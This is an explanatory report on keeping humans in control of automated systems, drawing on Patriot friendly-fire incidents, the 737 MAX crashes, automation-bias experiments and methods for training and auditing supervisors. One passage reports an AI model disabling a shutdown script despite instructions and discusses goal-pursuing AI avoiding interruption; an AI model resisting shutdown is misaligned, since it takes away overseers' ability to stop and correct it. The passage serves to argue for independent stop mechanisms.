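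On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no answer. The Tornado's crew didn't know that their transponder had a fault. The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of codes it could have used to identify the aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

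The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British board of inquiry, which had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. Americans for Responsible Innovation put it at less than ten seconds. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had little reason to think waiting was safer. The army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

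Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone had taken a second look and made a launcher ready. On 2 April, Patriot showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18.

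US Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from Hawley's account on important points. In the summary, two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and their matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley blames electromagnetic interference for the false track, while the summary does not explain the error. Neither account specifies how many seconds the operators had.

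The accounts also differ on blame. According to Hawley, an army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch, a judgment Hawley thought was made in hindsight. Central Command told reporters that no disciplinary action was warranted.

Sharkey cites both shootdowns as examples of what happens when operators have only a short time to veto an attack. This fits the F/A-18 shootdown if Hawley is right that the system fired without a deliberate human decision. It fits the Tornado shootdown less well, because the operators launched that missile themselves. More time would have helped them only if they had also had better information or a reason to wait.

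After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for controllers to give that approval, so the rule, which was still largely in place in 2017, effectively took Patriot out of combat. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not a war with nine missile engagements and 41,000 friendly flights. It called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. The army later added checks before firing and taught operators to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

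The British review of the Tornado's loss recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that a cockpit warning come on for every kind of transponder failure. These measures are meant to reveal a failed transponder, which a stop button on the missile battery could not do.

### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both aircraft had MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, and the sensor was wrong on both flights.

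The pilots could pause MCAS, deactivate it or take over manually. The switches for pausing it were on the control wheel and were the easiest to reach. They stopped or reversed the movement, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot let go. Two cutout switches deactivated MCAS by disconnecting the motor it used. Pilots could then adjust the tail by turning a wheel by hand.

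According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, the faulty sensor also made the control column vibrate, which warns of a stall. The pilots got further warnings that their two sets of speed and altitude readings disagreed, and they had to pull hard on the column to keep climbing. None of these signs identified MCAS as the cause or indicated which checklist to use first.

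Boeing had assumed that a crew would respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The crew that crashed took about eight seconds, as did the crew that faced the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before (NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*). In the budget above, those five extra seconds would use up half the margin, and they cover only an initial response, not a diagnosis.

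Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the tests reproduced only the movement of the tail and left out the vibrating control column and the disagreeing instruments. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing did not test repeated activations of MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes on the flight that crashed. Because the tests gave pilots one clear problem, they did not measure how fast pilots would deal with the several confusing problems that a real failure would cause.

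The two Lion Air flights suggest how much it helps to have someone in the cockpit who is not busy flying. On the earlier flight, an off-duty pilot in the observer's seat warned that the aircraft was diving, and the captain used the cutout switches and flew on by hand. The next day's crew had no such help and never used the switches, according to Indonesian investigators in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). The first officer began reading the procedure for unreliable airspeed about four minutes after the captain first asked for it. During that time, a controller gave them eight changes of heading.

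They might have acted sooner if they had been warned. The earlier captain reported the instrument alerts to an engineer but did not write down that the nose had kept dropping or that using the switches had stopped it. An organisation should record every use of a stop, including the successful ones.

The Ethiopian crew found the switches that disconnect the tail's motor, and the flight data are consistent with their having used them. The deactivation worked as designed, but it left the tail where MCAS had already moved it. The aircraft was therefore not in a safe state, and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the controls to hold it level. The data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact. After two brief nose-up adjustments, MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

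After the Lion Air crash, American regulators told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian flight crashed despite that instruction. The NTSB then recommended that manufacturers test their assumptions about pilots against every alert that a failure could produce, and that aircraft help pilots see which action comes first. The redesigned 737 MAX, which regulators cleared to fly in late 2020, compares readings from two sensors. MCAS now pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and never so far that a pilot can't counter it with the column alone. The redesign is a better remedy than asking pilots to react faster, because it gives them more time to understand the fault.

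### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how long drivers need to take control from an automated car. On average, they took a little under three seconds after a request or warning. They were slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road, and faster when the situation was urgent.

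The range of takeover times matters more than the average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing was urgent. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and they probably chose to take much of that time. Still, a car that hands over control ten seconds before a closed lane would depend on every driver recognising that the handover is urgent.

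Most of these takeover times also end when the driver steers, brakes or switches off the automation. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds and still not know what is in the next lane. Someone who plans a manual takeover of a drone should therefore time both taking the controls and making the first correct decision with them.

### When the link fails

A stop command cannot reach a drone that has lost contact because of a hill, a broken aerial or an enemy jammer. The UN draft therefore allows a built-in mechanism instead of a command. The main options carry different risks.

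| Mechanism | What it does | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry timer | Ends the attack after a set time | Civilians may arrive before the time is up |
| Geographic limit | Ends the attack at a boundary | Jamming can corrupt the drone's position; people inside the boundary get no protection |
| Self-deactivation | Makes the weapon inoperable, for example when a battery runs flat | Leaves explosives for a child or an enemy to find |
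| Self-destruction | Blows the weapon up | May hurt people nearby; if it fails, a live weapon remains |

A planner needs at least a timer or a boundary to end the attack, and either deactivation or destruction to deal with the weapon afterwards. Having both a timer and a boundary is safer, because the jammer that cuts the radio may also disrupt the satellite navigation that the boundary relies on, while a clock inside the drone keeps running. If the boundary fails, a drone that flies one kilometre a minute with a 20-minute timer could still end up 20 kilometres from where it lost contact.

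An existing protocol on landmines sets numerical limits on how often such mechanisms may fail. Of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a back-up that deactivates the mine must leave no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. A buyer of autonomous weapons can write similar limits into a contract.

Designers can also reverse the signal, so that the drone needs regular permission to continue and stops when it receives none. Train drivers' dead man's handles work this way. However, lost messages can cause false stops. If a message is due every second and 1% go missing at random, stopping after one missed message would interrupt the drone about 36 times an hour. Waiting for three misses in a row would reduce this to about once in 280 hours, but the drone would take two seconds longer to stop. Real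 losses come in clusters, so the team would have to measure them in the valley.

If drones stop when they lose contact, an enemy has a good reason to jam them, so armies are tempted to let them carry on. Whether a drone should continue depends on the target. An interceptor defending a ship against a missile may have to continue within its limits. A drone approaching a lorry on a public road should break off, because the operator can no longer stop it if a minibus appears.

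### Keeping the stop outside the system

A stop command should take effect regardless of what the drone's software calculates. If the software has misidentified a dairy lorry as a rocket launcher, the same error will lead it to calculate that the attack should continue. MCAS had this weakness. After each pause, it resumed because it still relied on the faulty sensor.

AI systems that pursue goals over many steps may also act to avoid being stopped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that continuing to operate can be useful for almost any objective, so a system might avoid interruption without any hostility or wish to survive. The paper does not claim that every capable system would do so, but there is some evidence of the behaviour. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had disabled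 a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. The reason is disputed and o3 is now an old model, but a stop mechanism that the system can edit is unreliable whatever the reason.

A separate, simpler mechanism should therefore stop the system. On the drone, it could be a circuit that disarms the warhead without going through the targeting computer. For an AI agent that pays invoices, it could be the bank cancelling the agent's access. Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window relies on the agent to interpret and follow the message. Even after the bank cancels access, somebody has to recall payments already under way and look for other programs the agent has started.

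Some machines can't be safely switched off at once. An aircraft needs time to level out, and a chemical plant needs time to cool. A fixed routine, tested in advance, can bring such a machine to a safe state within a set number of seconds. The routine may control how the machine stops, but it should not be able to prevent or postpone the stop.

### Why people leave a stop unused

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the conditions for intervening into two groups. The first covers the supervisor, who needs authority, skill, willingness, an accurate picture of the situation and coordination with others who share the job. The second covers how often intervention is needed, how much effort it takes, what it costs, how urgent it is, and what harm could follow from acting wrongly or not at all. The framework comes from expert discussion and is not backed by error rates,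 but it is useful for finding out why supervisors don't use a stop in everyday work that works in a test.

Often nothing is ready to take the system's place. Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide 1,000 claims a day, and its staff can decide only 200 by hand. If a manager switches the software off because of a suspected fault, 800 claims go undecided each day. After five working days, 4,000 claimants are waiting for money. A manager who foresees this may leave the software running and hope that the fault is small. To make switching it off practical, the office needs a fallback. It could continue existing payments at their last level, give new claimants an emergency sum, and have staff decide the cases the software would have refused.

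Herrmann also writes that people avoid emergency stops in general because the interruption is costly and restarting takes time, so they let the process run or find an unofficial workaround. Smaller stops help. If the benefits manager can hold only refusals for people with irregular earnings, the other claims can go ahead while someone investigates.

Fear of blame can have the same effect. If an operator aborts a strike and the lorry turns out to have carried rockets, everyone can see the mistake. If the operator lets the strike continue and kills a family, the log says that the system recommended it and the rules allowed it. An organisation can reduce this imbalance by agreeing beforehand how much doubt justifies a stop. If stopping has a cost *C* and the harm it would prevent is *H*, stopping is worthwhile when:

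probability of a fault > *C* / *H*

Suppose stopping a payment system for an hour costs £20,000, and a fault would send out £1 million in wrong payments that nobody could recover. The operator should stop the system if the chance of a fault is above 2%. Under that rule, as many as 49 in 50 stops could prove unnecessary, and the operator would still have been right to make each one. If a manager reprimands operators for false alarms, they will soon start waiting until they are sure. The calculation is harder to apply to deaths, which have no agreed price, but a commander can still state in writing that an operator who sees an unexpected civilian vehicle should abort without waiting for proof.

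Sometimes the supervisor has good reason to hesitate, because stopping the system would itself cause harm. Switching off an automated insulin pump leaves a patient without insulin unless someone gives it another way. Stopping a driverless car in the fast lane may cause a collision. In these cases, the designer has to build in a safe state so that the supervisor does not have to invent one during the emergency. For example, the pump could continue a basic insulin dose without the AI, and the car could have a separate set of controls for reaching the hard shoulder.

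## Training the supervisor, and what training cannot fix

A safe way to stop a system is useful only if the supervisor can tell when to use it. The UN elements, the American directive and the EU's AI Act all call for trained people, but none sets a syllabus or a pass mark. An experiment with military cadets suggests that training may help people resist a machine's wrong advice. But in a trial with doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, wrong advice still did considerable damage.

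### What a supervisor has to learn

The table applies the main parts of a course to the brigade that is searching for rocket launchers. The details are invented.

| What to learn | Example | How an instructor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself | Telling a launcher from a farm tanker in drone video | The reviewer sorts 50 vehicles without seeing the software's scores |
| The system's typical errors | The software often mistakes covered loads for launch tubes | The reviewer picks out the flags most likely to be wrong |
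| Conditions nobody tested | The developers used summer pictures, and the valley is now under snow | The reviewer notices the snow and asks for more evidence |
| Refusing and stopping | Rejecting a nomination, aborting a strike, appealing if a superior objects | The reviewer does each of these in time during a drill |

The snow example comes from *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff. The paper warns that a classifier trained on summer pictures of exposed targets is likely to make mistakes when it has to find half-hidden ones in winter. It also recommends that analysts look through some of the raw sensor data without AI cues, because a list of flagged vehicles doesn't include the ones the software missed.

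Knowing the AI's typical errors also makes the job more bearable. In a study by Faas and colleagues, people checking machine-graded answers felt better about looking for unearned points where they knew the AI was weak than about going through every answer. Knowledge of these errors goes out of date when developers retrain the software, so supervisors need a new briefing after each significant update.

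### Why unaided skill matters

A supervisor who disagrees with a machine has to judge which of them is more likely to be right. Suppose there are two possible answers, both equally common, and the two make their mistakes independently. If the supervisor is right in a share *h* of cases and the machine in a share *m*, then when they disagree:

probability that the supervisor is right = *h*(1 − *m*) / (*h*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*m*)

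When a supervisor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with a machine that is right 90% of the time, there is a 31% chance that the machine is wrong. The machine is more likely to be right, but a 31% chance of error is ample reason to look again before a strike. If fog cuts the machine's accuracy to 60% and the supervisor's stays at 80%, the chance that the machine is wrong rises to 73%. If the supervisor's accuracy also falls to 60%, they are equally likely to be right.

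The supervisor needs to be good at the task and to know how accurate they and the machine are under current conditions. Someone who has always worked with the machine's answer in view has no way to learn how accurate they are without it.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people's reliance on AI varies with their knowledge of it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

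In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from what the researchers called an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers said this adviser either had undergone extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a one-hour introduction to AI could make a wary supervisor overconfident.

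However, the study did not train anyone in AI. It compared people who already differed, and few were at the top of the scale: only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, because many participants had good reason to want help. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

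The results on skill fit the argument that supervisors should learn the task. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got them all wrong. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose with their background in AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%.

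### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to a wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. A good course should also teach people to give more weight to a well-tested adviser, as the cadets did. They changed their answers nearly twice as often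 for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

The experiment can't establish that a course produced this result. The cadets scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the public, and more of them studied science or engineering. They had also chosen a military career, and they took the test three years after the public did. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

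Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of trials compared with 45.1%. They take this as a sign that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. The figures support this only weakly, because they include everyone who kept their first answer. The cadets' 516 trials are about as many as 236 people would produce in all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the total seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change.

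Rejecting good advice is still a real danger. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A course that taught supervisors only to distrust machines would make such mistakes more likely.

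### When people have nothing to check against

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far more deference in a simulation of drone warfare. Participants saw eight pictures for about two thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

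The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible. In the first experiment, which had 135 participants, people still reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, which had 423 participants, they did so in 67.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

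Accuracy could fall below 50% because the robot disagreed at random with people who were usually right, so its objections were usually wrong. A participant in the second experiment who always deferred to it would have been right only about 35% of the time.

In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, even though they were right 65% of the time and the robot's answers were random. They could not discover this because nobody told them which answers were correct. Participants who kept their first answer had been more confident in it (about 67%) than those who deferred to the robot (about 50%).

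The experiments included no military sample, and Holbrook and colleagues say that the task did not resemble real targeting. Participants also had no evidence to consult once the symbol had vanished, whereas an analyst can usually reopen a video. The result is most relevant to supervisors who have only their memory or a vague impression to check the machine's answer against.

### Doctors who had taken a course

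*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether doctors remain vulnerable to this bias after training. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In summer 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources.

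Half of the doctors received the model's unaltered advice. For the others, the researchers planted wrong recommendations in three of the six cases. Other doctors, who did not know which group they were marking, scored the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors; after adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

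These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the errors lowered scores only in the other three, the drop there was about 28 points. The doctors did not have to look at the advice, but about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making AI advice optional to reduce overtrust, but this trial gives little reason to rely on that alone.

The trial does not show whether the course helped. Every participant had taken it, as Sánchez points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, so untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 30. An organisation can conclude only that a certificate in AI literacy does not protect its supervisors from wrong advice.

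Long professional experience is not enough either. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have, so the drop may be a different size in a hospital.

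A follow-up to the Pakistani trial changed what doctors saw on screen instead of the training course. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases, again with planted errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other kinds of language model. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

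This suggests that a trained person benefits from a warning about the case in front of them. But the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. In ordinary use, several models may make the same mistake, and the light would then stay green.

### Older findings on warnings, teams and accountability

Around 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied automation bias with simulated flying tasks. Participants watched instruments and had an automated aid that occasionally gave a wrong instruction or failed to report a problem. The aids were much simpler than current AI, but organisations still use the remedies these studies examined.

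Teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction from an automated aid, but no better at noticing problems the aid had failed to report. Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error. Holding people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced both.

Problems that the AI misses deserve more attention than they get, because most of the recent experiments tested only wrong advice. One exception, a study in Sánchez's review, tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers the AI had failed to flag, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the result agrees with the older work. A course should therefore include cases in which the AI fails to flag a real problem.

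The finding on accountability depends on what people are held accountable for. If a manager praises accuracy but promotes the reviewers who clear the most cases, the manager is holding reviewers accountable for speed.

### Skill loss

A supervisor who was good at the task when trained may get worse at it while the machine does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the live video of the bowel. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after.

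Before AI was introduced, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI (22.4%). That is about six fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 100 examined (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5 fewer).

The before-and-after design can't establish that AI caused the drop, because something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the mix of patients. Once AI was available, the patients examined without it may also have differed from those examined with it. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones. Three months is also too short to tell whether a loss will last.

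A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
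|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first and last periods. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI, but did not clearly keep the gain. They were still learning the job over roughly two years, which could have hidden some skill loss. A few did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period. The results for the experienced doctors are uncertain enough that a modest decline is possible.

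The two studies also measured skill at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may dip during exposure and recover later. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a supervisor, who has to judge the AI while using it every day.

People can also pick up a machine's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. They did not make fewer of these errors as they continued alone, which suggests that they had learned the wrong rule. Reviewers who learn to recognise launchers from the software's own labels may come to share its blind spots, and then agree with it because they make the same mistakes.

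### Comparing training methods

No published trial appears to have directly compared the main methods of training supervisors. The evidence for each method is uneven and mostly indirect.

| Method | Best evidence | What it may improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing errors during practice | One small experiment from 2008 | How thoroughly people check advice | People may look only for the errors they have seen |
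| Working without the system at intervals | Two colonoscopy studies of skill loss, neither of which tested this remedy | Unaided skill, and knowledge of it | Cases handled this way lose the machine's help |
| Feedback on one's own overrides | Laboratory tasks that reveal the right answer | Knowledge of when to trust oneself or the machine | Often nobody learns the right answer |
| Simulating rare failures | Practice in aviation; reasoning | Recognition of events that people seldom meet at work | People may learn the script |

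Showing supervisors the system's errors during training has the most direct support. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. The training reduced insufficient checking but did not eliminate it.

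A practice session has to contain more errors than trainees will see at work, since a realistic rate would waste everyone's time. But if 12 of 40 practice recommendations are wrong and only 2 in 100 are wrong at work, trainees may leave far too suspicious of the recommendations. They should learn the real rate and practise at it for a while before starting the job.

Working without the system keeps supervisors familiar with the task and shows how accurate they currently are on their own. The brigade could give each reviewer ten videos a week without the software's scores and compare their answers with later, better pictures. If some of the videos contain vehicles that the software did not flag, the exercise also checks for missed targets, as Lowrance and colleagues recommend. In medicine, supervisors can practice on recorded cases so that no patient is deprived of a useful tool.

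The participants in Holbrook's experiments got no feedback. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes many laboratory studies in which people see the true answer after each decision, which gives them a sense of how well they and the machine perform. People in such studies trust a more accurate machine more. But feedback alone is not enough. In Marusich and colleagues' research, participants who read AI explanations also learned the right answer each time and still could not tell good advice from bad.

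Feedback at work is also uneven. If a reviewer rejects a lorry as a target and the brigade leaves it alone, it may drive off and nobody will find out what it was carrying. If the reviewer approves the strike, the missile may destroy the evidence. The organisation has to choose some accepted and rejected cases at random and spend money on finding out what the targets really were. Reviewing only the overrides would miss the cases where people accepted a recommendation they should have doubted.

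Simulation is most useful for failures that a supervisor would otherwise first meet in an emergency. Someone who reviews 12 cases a day will see a one-in-2,000 failure about once every 167 working days, but a simulator can present ten in an afternoon. The instructor should vary and combine the failures, because even retrained Patriot crews made mistakes when a test departed from the script.

An organisation with a small budget could start by showing supervisors errors during practice and having them work regularly without the system, because both use old cases it already has. It should add simulation wherever a single failure could kill someone.

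### What no course can supply

Training helps people make better use of the evidence, time and authority they have. A well-trained analyst may be quicker to ask how old the picture of a target is, but if it is out of date, somebody still has to provide a new one.

Training cannot remove the limit on time either. Colonel Meyer's two reviewers can properly judge only 24 of the day's 40 nominations. Even if a course achieved the excellent result of cutting each review from 30 minutes to 24 with no loss of care, they could judge only 30, and ten would still not get a proper review.

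A course can teach an official how to refuse a recommendation, but it can't ensure that superiors will let the refusal stand. If they reverse every override, officials will learn more from that than from the course. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if armies instruct staff, through standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from a decision made higher up, not from the operator's bias.

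More training is easy to order after an accident because nothing else has to change. A manager can first test whether it is the right remedy. Suppose trained reviewers miss 11 of 20 known errors at their normal pace. If a similar group given twice as much time misses only four, the reviewers need more time. If they find the errors only when given the original video, the screen leaves out too much information. If they notice the errors but approve the cases anyway, the manager should find out how the last reviewer who refused to approve a case was treated.

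## Testing whether the supervisor's control is real

An organisation can train its supervisors, give them time and authority, and still not know whether they catch the machine's mistakes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that declaring human oversight does not prove it exists. An auditor who doesn't report to the team running the system can check in five steps:

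1. Trace one decision to a named person.
2. Replay what that person saw.
3. Plant errors and count how many the supervisors catch.
4. Time a stop.
5. Compare the outcomes with and without the supervisor.

Doing the trace first saves work, because if it shows that a superior reverses every refusal, there is little point in measuring how accurately the supervisor refuses.

### Tracing and replaying a decision

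The auditor should pick a past outcome at random, such as a strike or a cancelled benefit, so that the organisation can't offer its best case. The auditor then works backwards and lists everyone whose decision made that outcome possible. In Colonel Meyer's brigade, the list might include the reviewer who accepted a lorry at 14:06, the officer who ordered the strike, and the colonel, who signed for the threshold. If nobody signed for the filter that removed the lorry's fuel receipt, the auditor has found a decision that no one is responsible for.

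The auditor then asks each person separately what they decided, what they knew about the system's usual errors, and what would have happened if they had refused. Their answers can reveal that two reviewers each thought the other was checking the map. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who has which task, authority and information. When they applied it to hiring, they found a similar risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

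For weapons, Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) adds questions about the technology. The auditor should ask which other objects match the profile the weapon searches for, whether a commander can know where and when it may strike, and whether anyone can deactivate it or change its limits after launch. Article 36 also calls for another review when the software changes, so an audit of an earlier version may be of little use for the current one.

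To replay the decision, the auditor reconstructs the screen as it was at 14:06, with the same software version and evidence. Another qualified reviewer judges the case from that screen in the same amount of time, and then again from the complete file, including what the filter removed. If the new reviewer approves the strike from the screen but rejects it from the file, the original reviewer probably lacked information. If the new reviewer rejects the strike from the screen alone, the auditor should look for pressure, haste or poor training.

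The new reviewer must not know what happened after the strike, because the clues look obvious to anyone who knows that the lorry was carrying milk. Several reviewers are better than one, since a single reviewer may simply be more cautious than the person whose decision they are replaying. The organisation can't establish what anyone approved unless it can reconstruct what was on the screen.

### Why an override rate proves little

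Organisations can easily count how often supervisors override the system, but the number is hard to interpret. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and two supervisors each override 50. One may have caught every error, while the other, choosing at random, would catch only two or three on average, because 5% of the recommendations are wrong.

Two other measures distinguish them:

share of errors caught = wrong recommendations overridden / all wrong recommendations

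share of overrides that were right = wrong recommendations overridden / all overrides

| Supervisor | Overrides | Wrong recommendations overridden | Share of errors caught | Share of overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 5% | 5% |
| Suspicious | 200 | 45 | 90% | 23% |
| Reluctant | 10 | 10 | 20% | 100% |

An auditor needs both measures because the suspicious supervisor catches most errors but also rejects 155 sound recommendations, while the reluctant supervisor is right every time they object but lets 40 errors through. If there are more than two possible answers, the auditor should also check the answer the supervisor chose instead, because a supervisor can replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

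Like the entropy measure of responsibility, an override rate counts a supervisor's influence whether or not it helps. A rate of zero is more informative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. But this holds only over enough cases. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a batch of 50 has about a 61% chance of containing no errors.

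The share of errors a supervisor catches is hard to measure in everyday work, because nobody knows how many the supervisor missed. An auditor can estimate it by checking a random sample of the recommendations the supervisor accepted. Suppose a supervisor overrides 50 of 1,000 recommendations, and 30 of those overrides are correct. The auditor checks a random 100 of the 950 accepted recommendations and finds three errors. That suggests about 28 missed errors among all 950, so the supervisor caught about half of the errors. But with only three errors in the sample, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80, and the share caught from 27% to 75%.

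### Planting errors

Testing with planted errors is more precise for the same effort, because the auditor knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. The best errors to plant come from real cases whose correct answers have since become clear. The auditor mixes them with sound recommendations, presents the mix at the reviewers' normal pace, and counts both the errors they catch and the sound recommendations they reject. The organisation should choose the pass mark beforehand, or it may be tempted to accept whatever score the reviewers get.

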